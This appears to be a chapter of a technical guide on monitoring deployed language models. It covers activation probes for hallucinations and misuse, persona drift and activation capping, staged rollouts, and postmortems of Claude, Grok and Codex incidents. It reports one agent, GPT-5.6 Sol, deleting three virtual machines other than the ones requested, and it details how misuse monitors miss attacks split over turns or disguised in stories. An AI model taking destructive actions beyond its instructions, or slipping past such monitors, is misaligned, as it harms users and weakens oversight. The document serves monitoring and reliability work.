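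To find the probe's weights, a developer collects examples with known labels, such as true and invented statements, and fits a logistic regression to them. Tillman and Mossing (2025) describe this as the baseline approach in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. The probe leaves the model's own weights unchanged and adds very little computation, because the model has already computed the activations.

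### Probes for invented details

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They had open models answer thousands of questions at length. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each name or date and labelled it as supported or not. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

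For Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long factual answers, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The probe did equally well on long answers to medical questions, which were not in its training data, while semantic entropy fell to 0.60. Adding a small set of trainable weights to the model raised the probe's scores to about 0.90 and 0.91, but this can change the model's answers. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

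These scores are still too low for automatic blocking. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the linear probe detected 65% of the invented details in the factual answers and the version with added weights detected 72%. The false alarm rate applies to each name or date, so if false alarms were independent, an answer with 20 correct details would have an 88% chance of at least one. Obeso and colleagues also let the probe stop an answer and replace it with "I don't know". To reduce invented answers meaningfully, they had to lose about half of the correct ones, and they concluded that the method wasn't reliable enough for production.

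The probe could still help by highlighting details a pharmacist should check. But it may miss the error in "You can take ibuprofen with lisinopril", because both medicines exist and only the claim about combining them is unsafe. However, the probes detected many wrong answers to maths problems, so they may respond to more than invented names.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The Google DeepMind researchers trained the probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data included attack requests labelled by security experts, ordinary traffic, and harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They tested the probes on kinds of input missing from the training data, including prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

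The simplest probe averages its score over every token, so it failed on these long prompts. Suppose a 100-token attack scores +5 per token and the 900,000 ordinary tokens around it score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The probe the researchers selected takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify the same requests from their text.

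| | Averaging probe | Ten-token probe | Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks, disguised in a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms, ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, very long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

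Keeping the highest score can cause the opposite problem, because a million tokens provide many chances for one harmless passage to score highly. One such design flagged 82% of the long ordinary prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the text classifiers. Kramár and colleagues got the best results by sending Flash the 8% of requests for which the probe's result was least certain. This combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The measure of overall error gives false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as much weight as missed attacks, so a low error doesn't mean that the system catches nearly every attack.

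### How a conversation changes a model's character

Language models learn from text by and about many people and characters. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. But each reply depends on the whole conversation, including the model's own earlier replies. After dozens of intimate messages, the text may look more like a conversation between confidants than a customer-service chat, and the model may reply as a confidant would. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself.

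In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced persona vectors, which measure how strongly a model shows a trait such as sycophancy. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a version of their method. The researchers ask a model 40 questions under instructions that encourage a trait and again under instructions that discourage it. Another model rates how strongly each answer shows the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the two sets of average activations:

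v = mean activations with the trait − mean activations without it

If the average activations were (0.9, 0.2) for sycophantic answers and (0.3, 0.6) for honest ones, subtracting the second from the first would give v = (0.6, −0.4). To measure the trait in a new answer, a developer multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in v and adds the results, as *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does for traits that affect play. Activations of (0.8, 0.3) would score 0.36, and activations of (0.4, 0.5) only 0.04. The developer can also strengthen the trait by adding a multiple of v to the model's activations as it writes, or weaken it by subtracting one.

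Readings of a model's internal signals can reveal changes that ordinary tests miss. In Kaplan's experiments, when reasoning was on, these readings changed much more than the model's behaviour did.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for one direction in a model's activations that measures how far the model has moved from its default character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations from answers in which the model fully played its role, then subtracted this average from the average for the model's ordinary answers to get the Assistant Axis. A separate analysis of how the roles differed produced a similar direction in all three models.

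The researchers then ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation and other models playing the users. The models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with coding and writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model to describe its inner experience or asked for a particular literary voice tended to cause the most drift.

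The latest message had the most influence on where the next answer fell on the axis, and its content explained 53% to 77% of the variation. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information, and the model gave unethical advice. After the user asked several practical questions, the model's position on the axis returned to normal, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

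*ContextEcho* (2026) found similar drift in the text of long coding sessions with 23 frontier models from ten organisations. Some models drifted substantially, mostly in how they described themselves and in their tone. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored their usual manner, but summarising the earlier session to save space did not reliably do so. These sessions were much longer than Lu and colleagues' coding conversations, which may explain why coding appeared safe in their study but not in this one.

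### Limiting the activation

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to stop the drift, which they call activation capping. It changes the activations only when they fall too far from the assistant end of the axis:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 2. If the position is 3, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 0.5, the minimum is −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5 × v and moves the position back to 2. The researchers had to apply the formula in several layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80.

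On 1,100 prompts that used a role to get harmful answers, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. Without capping, such prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work with it. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and some rose slightly. The researchers chose the best settings using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat better than new prompts would give.

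The evidence for ordinary conversations is thinner. Lu and colleagues replayed the user messages from a few conversations that had gone badly, this time with capping. In one, the user mentioned that relatives were worried about their beliefs, and Qwen had replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it gave measured answers and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the danger. These cases are encouraging, but a developer can't use them to estimate how many customers would benefit.

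### What runs in commercial services

Probes that detect misuse have the clearest evidence of commercial use. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has put them into public versions of Gemini, but give no detection or false alarm rates from live traffic. Anthropic measured refusals by its own two-stage system on production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe for that system, which reads Claude Sonnet 4's activations. Averaging the probe's score with a small text classifier's score worked better than a group of text classifiers that needed more compute.

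These systems detect dangerous requests and answers, so they are only indirect evidence that a probe would catch bad advice about ibuprofen. The measurements of hallucination probes and activation capping described above come from open models, and Lu and colleagues consider capping in production an unsolved problem. The models they tested also had no reasoning training or had reasoning turned off. Another form of steering has come closer to commercial use, as Anthropic listed steering vectors among the methods for Fable 5's hidden safeguard. It replaced that safeguard soon after launch.

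Companies that run probes on open models have to match each activation to the right conversation, because serving software batches requests. *Undercurrent* (November 2026) describes a system that does this for vLLM. Some of its probes can stop an answer while the model is writing it, and others only record scores in the background. The operator has to supply the trained probes and choose whether an answer should go ahead if a probe fails.

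Rounding differences on the chips seem to be a minor problem for probes. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes on three small models with different batch sizes and number formats. Only 0.076% of verdicts changed when the probe read the end of the same prompt, compared with 12.9% when rounding had led the model to write different text. Most of the instability therefore came from differences in the model's answers. The probes classified film reviews and spam, so a probe for medical errors could behave differently.

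### When the inputs or the model change

A probe trained on one set of examples may fail on others. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested detectors based on individual neurons across six domains, including law, finance and science. Their average AUROC fell from 0.783 in the domain they were trained on to 0.563 in a new one, which is not much better than guessing.

Other designs lose less: *TriLens* (2026) reports a fall from 0.907 to 0.848 when its detector moved between four question sets. Those sets may differ less than law and medicine do, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that direct transfer is hard but that simple probes adapt quickly to a new domain. Broad training data also helps, but *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that developers almost always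 train these probes on artificial examples, which may leave out what real customers write.

A model update changes the activations, so the developer has to check the probe again and may have to retrain it. The developer can often reuse the labelled data. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, a probe for a Mistral model did about as well when trained on Llama's answers as on Mistral's own. The developer should also check the probe again after changing the reasoning settings. Althoubi found that when Qwen3 8B's final answer had a higher probability, it was more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but less likely to be correct with reasoning on.

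### Whether the direction measures character or style

Lu and colleagues' axis may partly measure tone. Pushing a model far from the assistant end often produced mystical, theatrical prose, and the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, although the demon gave more harmful answers. An alarm based on the axis could therefore go off when the pharmacy assistant sends a warm, poetic reply to a bereaved customer, but not when it recommends a dangerous dose in its normal voice.

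The best reply to this objection is that capping the axis should not have prevented so many harmful answers if the axis measured only style. But the axis can influence harm without measuring it precisely. In a test of many roles, a model's position on the axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with its later rate of harmful answers, which accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation. A low reading is therefore enough reason to review a conversation, but not to end it.

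Persona vectors have the same weakness. *PERSONA* (2026) found a correlation of 0.60 between the vectors for nervousness and carelessness, so a reading of one will partly reflect the other. When the researchers steered a model towards nervousness, carelessness changed less. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) warns that stronger steering can make the text worse and that the AI judge's preferences may affect the results. A developer could test for overlap between traits using pairs of answers with the same tone but different advice.

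### What outsiders can check

The pharmacy can't run a probe inside a closed model such as Claude or GPT, because the provider doesn't share the activations. It can still use a version of semantic entropy that needs only the answers, which Farquhar and colleagues used on GPT-4. To avoid making customers wait, the pharmacy could send the model a sample of common questions overnight, ten times each, and have a pharmacist review those with the highest entropy.

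A developer could also run the closed model's answers through an open model that has its own probe. The AUROC of Obeso and colleagues' probes usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when they were used on another model's answers. This method takes more computation than a built-in probe. It also works less well when the answers come from a larger model, perhaps because the smaller model with the probe contains too little information to distinguish correct details from errors.

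Customers need the provider's help to detect a shift in the closed model's own activations. The provider could attach a drift score to each reply, but customers would have to take the score on trust unless an independent auditor could test the probe that produces it.

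## Release tests, staged rollouts and rollbacks

Any change to a service's weights, instructions, settings or serving software can make its answers worse, so careful providers release changes in steps and keep the old version ready to restore.

### From the first test to full release

Suppose the developer behind the pharmacy assistant has trained a new version of its model. A typical release would go like this:

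1. The developer runs regression tests, which put the same questions to the old and new versions and look for anything that has become worse.
2. Its own staff use the new version for their daily work.
3. It starts a staged rollout, also called a canary release, by sending perhaps 1% of live traffic to the new version.
4. It compares the two versions over the same hours, because the questions people ask change with the time of day and the news.
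5. If the results hold up, it raises the share in steps until everyone has the new version.
6. If it finds a fault at any stage, it rolls back, which means returning traffic to the old version.

A staged rollout limits the harm from a bad update. If a new version raises the rate of unsafe answers from 2% to 3% and the service gets a million questions a day, a full release would cause 10,000 extra unsafe answers on the first day. A 1% rollout would cause 100. The new version would still answer 10,000 questions that day, enough to detect the rise if someone grades the answers.

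A staged rollout makes the service less consistent while it lasts, since two customers can get different versions at the same time. Assigning each customer, rather than each request, to a version at least stops the assistant from changing in the middle of a conversation.

Rollbacks take time. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Conversations that began under the faulty version also still contain its replies, which the restored model reads as context.

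New serving software needs a different test, because it should produce the same numbers as the old software apart from rounding. In July 2026, OpenAI described changes that had cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, by 20%. The model had written some of the new low-level code, and OpenAI used a tool called FpSan to help check the code's arithmetic.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

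Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three faults in its serving software made Claude's answers worse between early August and mid-September 2025. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for equal quality on all of them.

The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming option to read a million tokens at once. Those servers gave worse answers to shorter requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to them, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

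About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even a small fault can affect that many people. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up questions would probably go there too. The misrouted share was far lower on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

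On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers behind its own API. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

The compiler fault was the hardest to find. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a chip, and this one's instructions ran some steps in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit. Different parts of the system could therefore identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes left out when the system picked the next one. Anthropic had noticed the problem at temperature zero in December 2024 and added a workaround. On 26 August 2025, it released new sampling code that it believed fixed the cause, and removed the workaround.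 But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in "approximate top-k", a fast way to find the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Dropping the most likely token can reverse an answer. In the earlier example at temperature 1, dropping "No" would raise the chance that the pharmacy assistant starts its answer with "Yes" from 24.5% to 73%. At temperature zero, the assistant would approve the ibuprofen every time.

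The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code for that model on 4 September. It rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported similar symptoms, and later Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it never reproduced the fault in that model. It also switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, which was slightly less efficient.

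### How a small fault disappears in an average

Anthropic had followed most of the usual release steps, including benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and small canary groups, but they did not catch the misrouting.

Anthropic hasn't published how often misrouted requests failed. Suppose 5% of answers normally fail, but 25% fail when the request is misrouted. If misrouting affects 0.8% of requests, the overall failure rate rises only from 5% to 5.16%. The table uses the same sample-size formula as before.

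| What the developer compares | Failure rates | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.18% misrouted | 5% and 5.036% | about 5.8 million |
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted | 5% and 5.16% | about 295,000 |
| All traffic, 16% misrouted | 5% and 8.2% | about 940 |
| Healthy servers and faulty servers | 5% and 25% | about 50 |

If a canary group receives 10,000 requests a day, a developer would need about two weeks to detect a fault that affects 0.8% of those requests, even if they graded every answer and compared the group with all the remaining traffic.

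Comparing groups of servers directly is thousands of times more efficient, but the developer has to record which server, chip type and software version produced each answer. Checking 100 groups would also require a much stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, though about 110 answers from each group would still be enough. The method works only if the developer groups the answers by something that affects whether the fault appears. The compiler fault depended on batch size, so a comparison between server groups could have missed it.

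Anthropic gave other reasons why the faults were hard to find. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that checks only the final result can miss the damage. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users hadn't reported. Because the faults had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

Users reported the problems before tests detected them. Anthropic couldn't distinguish the early August complaints from the usual ones, but by the end of the month they were frequent and persistent enough that it opened an investigation. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but the company didn't immediately connect the two. Specific examples of odd behaviour then helped it tell the faults apart.

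Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and a check for unexpected characters before each deployment. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems and to develop better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy. Continuous testing helps only if the tests reach every part of the system. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about 8 of 1,000 test questions sent through the normal route would reach the wrong servers, adding one or two failures to the usual 50.

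### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next major failure came from the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code. These changes also affected Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, and the toolkit developers use to build their own agents. Customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

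Anthropic made one of these changes openly. On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the product appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. A message in the product explained the change, and users could switch back. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but most stayed on the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and called the change "the wrong tradeoff". Because most users kept the default, changing it changed how the service behaved for them, so providers should test a new default as carefully as a new model.

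On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. It also reuses saved calculations for earlier text, which makes requests cheaper, but these expire after a period of inactivity. Anthropic wanted to reduce the cost to users of returning to a session after more than an hour by removing old reasoning once, before the service processed everything again. Instead, the software removed reasoning on every later turn, including the reasoning behind the current task if the user sent a message partway through it.

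The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. The missing text also stopped the service from reusing saved calculations, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

An experiment with a different model suggests that keeping earlier reasoning can greatly improve performance. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a series of interactive puzzles. When the software kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off, the model scored about three times as high and produced a sixth as much output. Because the result combines both settings, it doesn't measure the effect of keeping the reasoning alone.

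Anthropic's bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests imitate. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one suppressed the bug in most sessions even when staff tried the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the company already knew which code to check.

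The last change was meant to curb Opus 4.7's tendency to write at length. Anthropic released the model on 16 April with a system prompt that told Claude to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final answers under 100 words. Several weeks of testing had found no problem. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

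A drop this small is easy to miss. If the share of tasks solved fell from 70% to 67%, a developer would need about 3,750 independent tasks per version to detect the change reliably. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, has 500. A single run of a standard benchmark would probably not reveal the drop, even if both versions were tested on the same tasks.

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers get. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to measure the effect of individual lines. Any change that might make the model less capable would get a longer trial period and a gradual rollout. The company said users had made it possible to find and fix the problems by sending feedback or posting reproducible examples.

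### Changes to instructions and settings

Instructions are the easiest part of a service to change, but even a small change can cause serious problems. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt in the early hours of 14 May. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

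Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler in public replies. This time xAI blamed an update to software upstream of the model. The update was live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions that told Grok not to worry about causing offence and to match the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok's replies to extremist posts were often extremist too. xAI said that the underlying model was not at fault, removed the old code and rewrote the system around the model.

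The May measures addressed unauthorised prompt edits by employees. They didn't ensure that anyone would test the combined instructions after a software update, and publishing a prompt doesn't show how a model will respond to it. Testing the model with the new instructions on a few hundred hostile posts before release might well have exposed the July failure, because the behaviour was common and easy to recognise.

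Customers' own instructions can cause similar problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, and deleted three others instead. OpenAI had found that such behaviour could be more pronounced when the system prompt emphasised persistence. A business that adds "don't give up" to its agent's instructions should therefore test what the agent does when it gets stuck.

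OpenAI also changed GPT-5.6 Sol's settings soon after the model's general release on 9 July 2026. Users of Codex, the company's programming agent, complained that the model's "juice values", an internal measure of reasoning effort, had fallen. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, replied that OpenAI had run "some experiments where reasoning efforts were changed" and had since reverted them. The company had been trying to find out why the model was using up customers' allowances too quickly. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Sottiaux's statement.

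This confirms that the settings changed, but the statement omits whether they were raised or lowered, how many users were in the experiments and how long the experiments lasted. thezvi adds that Sol reasoned one level harder than its setting indicated for its first few days. If so, some users may have mistaken the return to the intended level for a cut, and benchmark scores from those days may reflect a higher setting than the one the tester chose.

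The same statement announced a smaller context limit, the amount of text the model can consider at once. OpenAI had raised it to 372,000 tokens for Sol, found that this used more of customers' allowances than it intended, and returned it to 272,000. Vaughan (2026), in *The 272K Reality*, dates the cut to 13 July and calculates that the usable amount fell from 353,400 tokens to 258,400. A long programming session would then need summarising sooner, with some loss of detail. Release notes on 18 July described the new figure as a correction. Sottiaux's explanation was more useful to customers because it included OpenAI's trade-off and its plan to raise the limit again.

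### Complaints and confirmed faults

Some users will think a model has become worse even when nothing has changed. Suppose a million people each have 20 conversations a month with a service that fails 5% of the time. The average user sees one failure a month, but about 16,000 people will see four or more by chance. If a small fraction of them post about it, the provider's forums will receive many sincere reports of a decline that didn't happen.

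Reports that a model has got worse often end unresolved, as in *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Several users thought the model had declined, and one had gone back to older models for difficult work. A reply asked for session records that staff could trace. The user who tried again afterwards couldn't tell whether anything had been fixed. These posts are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove there was a fault.

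Other complaints include measurements but remain unconfirmed. Vaughan cites one Codex user's log in which the average request took 18 seconds on 12 July 2026 and 59 seconds a week later. The log is good evidence that service slowed for that user, but it doesn't show that answers got worse, and the explanations in the post are guesses. *GPT-5.6 Sol Cheats the Test* (Vaughan, 2026) also describes reports that some Codex users were getting Sol in June while the menu showed GPT-5.5. Users inferred this from a hidden setting and thought it was probably a trial with a random group.

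Providers can miss real faults too. In October 2025, Sottiaux's team investigated months of complaints about Codex. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. The report blamed smaller faults combined with gradual shifts in behaviour, some caused by new features such as summarising long conversations. According to Apidog's *Is CodeX Getting Dumber?*, OpenAI retired some older hardware and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off for particular users. Sixty independent switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, so no company could test them all.

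A developer, johnzfitch, later found a fault that had been live throughout that investigation. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* traces it to a security change that OpenAI released on 1 October 2025. The developer reported the fault 99 days later, on 8 January 2026, with its cause, benchmarks and steps to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day. This is the developer's own account, and the fault may have affected few people. But it shows that a company can act much faster on a reproducible report than on a general complaint.

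The wording of status pages adds to the confusion, because "degraded" can mean that a service is slow, unavailable or giving wrong answers. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) concerns requests that returned errors on 27 November, with no sign that the answers were worse. When OpenAI opened *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on 27 October, it said only that it was investigating a potential issue in three parts of its API. Customers need to know which kind of problem occurred, because only wrong answers require them to check what the service has already told people.

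### Whether the promised fixes worked

Anthropic's 2025 measures seem to have helped with the kind of fault that prompted them. When complaints about Claude Code arrived in 2026, the company could "immediately confirm" that its API and the servers behind it were working properly. In 2025, it had taken weeks to discover that they were malfunctioning. But this is the company's own account, and it didn't explain how it checked.

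The measures did little to catch faults elsewhere in the product. Tests that send questions straight to the model can't detect a bug in how Claude Code edits a conversation. In both years, Anthropic at first couldn't tell the complaints from normal variation, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problem. The misrouting lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix, and the erased reasoning lasted 15. The lower effort setting lasted 34 days. Anthropic knew about that change from the start and was slow only to accept that users disliked it.

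Later incidents don't yet provide a good test of the April 2026 promises. The November errors in Fable 5.2 were a different kind of failure, and so were the June errors described in Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), when about 10% of requests to the affected models failed. Anthropic posted a notice six minutes after those errors began and resolved the incident in about two hours. Software can count failed requests automatically, but someone has to evaluate fluent answers to notice that they have got worse.

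OpenAI's record is also mixed. Editor J reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that Sottiaux acknowledged on 15 May 2026 that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours, and announced a fix the next day. That was much faster than the response to the 2025 complaints, but one short incident can't show that detection has improved in general. Better fault detection wouldn't have prevented the experiments with Sol's reasoning effort two months later, because OpenAI changed the settings on purpose. Customers needed notice of those changes or a way to opt out.

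### Version pinning and change notices

Version pinning gives API customers some control over when their service changes. A customer who requests a fixed, named version keeps the same weights until the provider retires them. Names such as gpt-5-chat-latest give no such control because they move to newer models automatically. Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026* reports that another such name, "chat-latest", gave customers access to GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model for everyday chat.

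Providers also differ in how much notice they give. In their 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised API customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and Google promised two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind a "latest" name. These promises cover which model customers get, but not every change to the chips, serving software or safety filters.

Chat app users get less control. Codersera reports that paying ChatGPT users could keep the previous model, GPT-5.3 Instant, for three months. They couldn't freeze the app's instructions or other settings. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced that Sol would give more focused and factually reliable answers in the app. The model kept its name, and DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* explains that the update changed its behaviour in ChatGPT but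 not what it could do in the API. Because OpenAI announced the change, users who noticed a new style could find out why.

Anthropic also wrote in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, and in April 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. Lowering Claude Code's default effort arguably complied with the wording of these promises, since the model was the same and users could change the setting. But Fable 5's hidden safeguard, two months later, deliberately weakened some answers. Customers can check a promise about versions and dates more easily than these broader promises, which depend on Anthropic's intentions.

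Pinning wouldn't have prevented most of the failures described here. A customer who pinned Sonnet 4 in August 2025 could still have had requests go to the wrong servers. Codex users couldn't have avoided the smaller context limit by keeping an old copy of the program, because OpenAI's servers supplied the limit. Pinning also delays improvements, including safety fixes, and the developer eventually retires the pinned version.

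If the pharmacy pins its model, it should still send the service a fixed set of medicine questions every week and record each answer with the version name and settings used. When the provider announces a retirement date, the pharmacy should compare the old and new versions on those questions while both are available, so that it can adjust its instructions before customers use the replacement.
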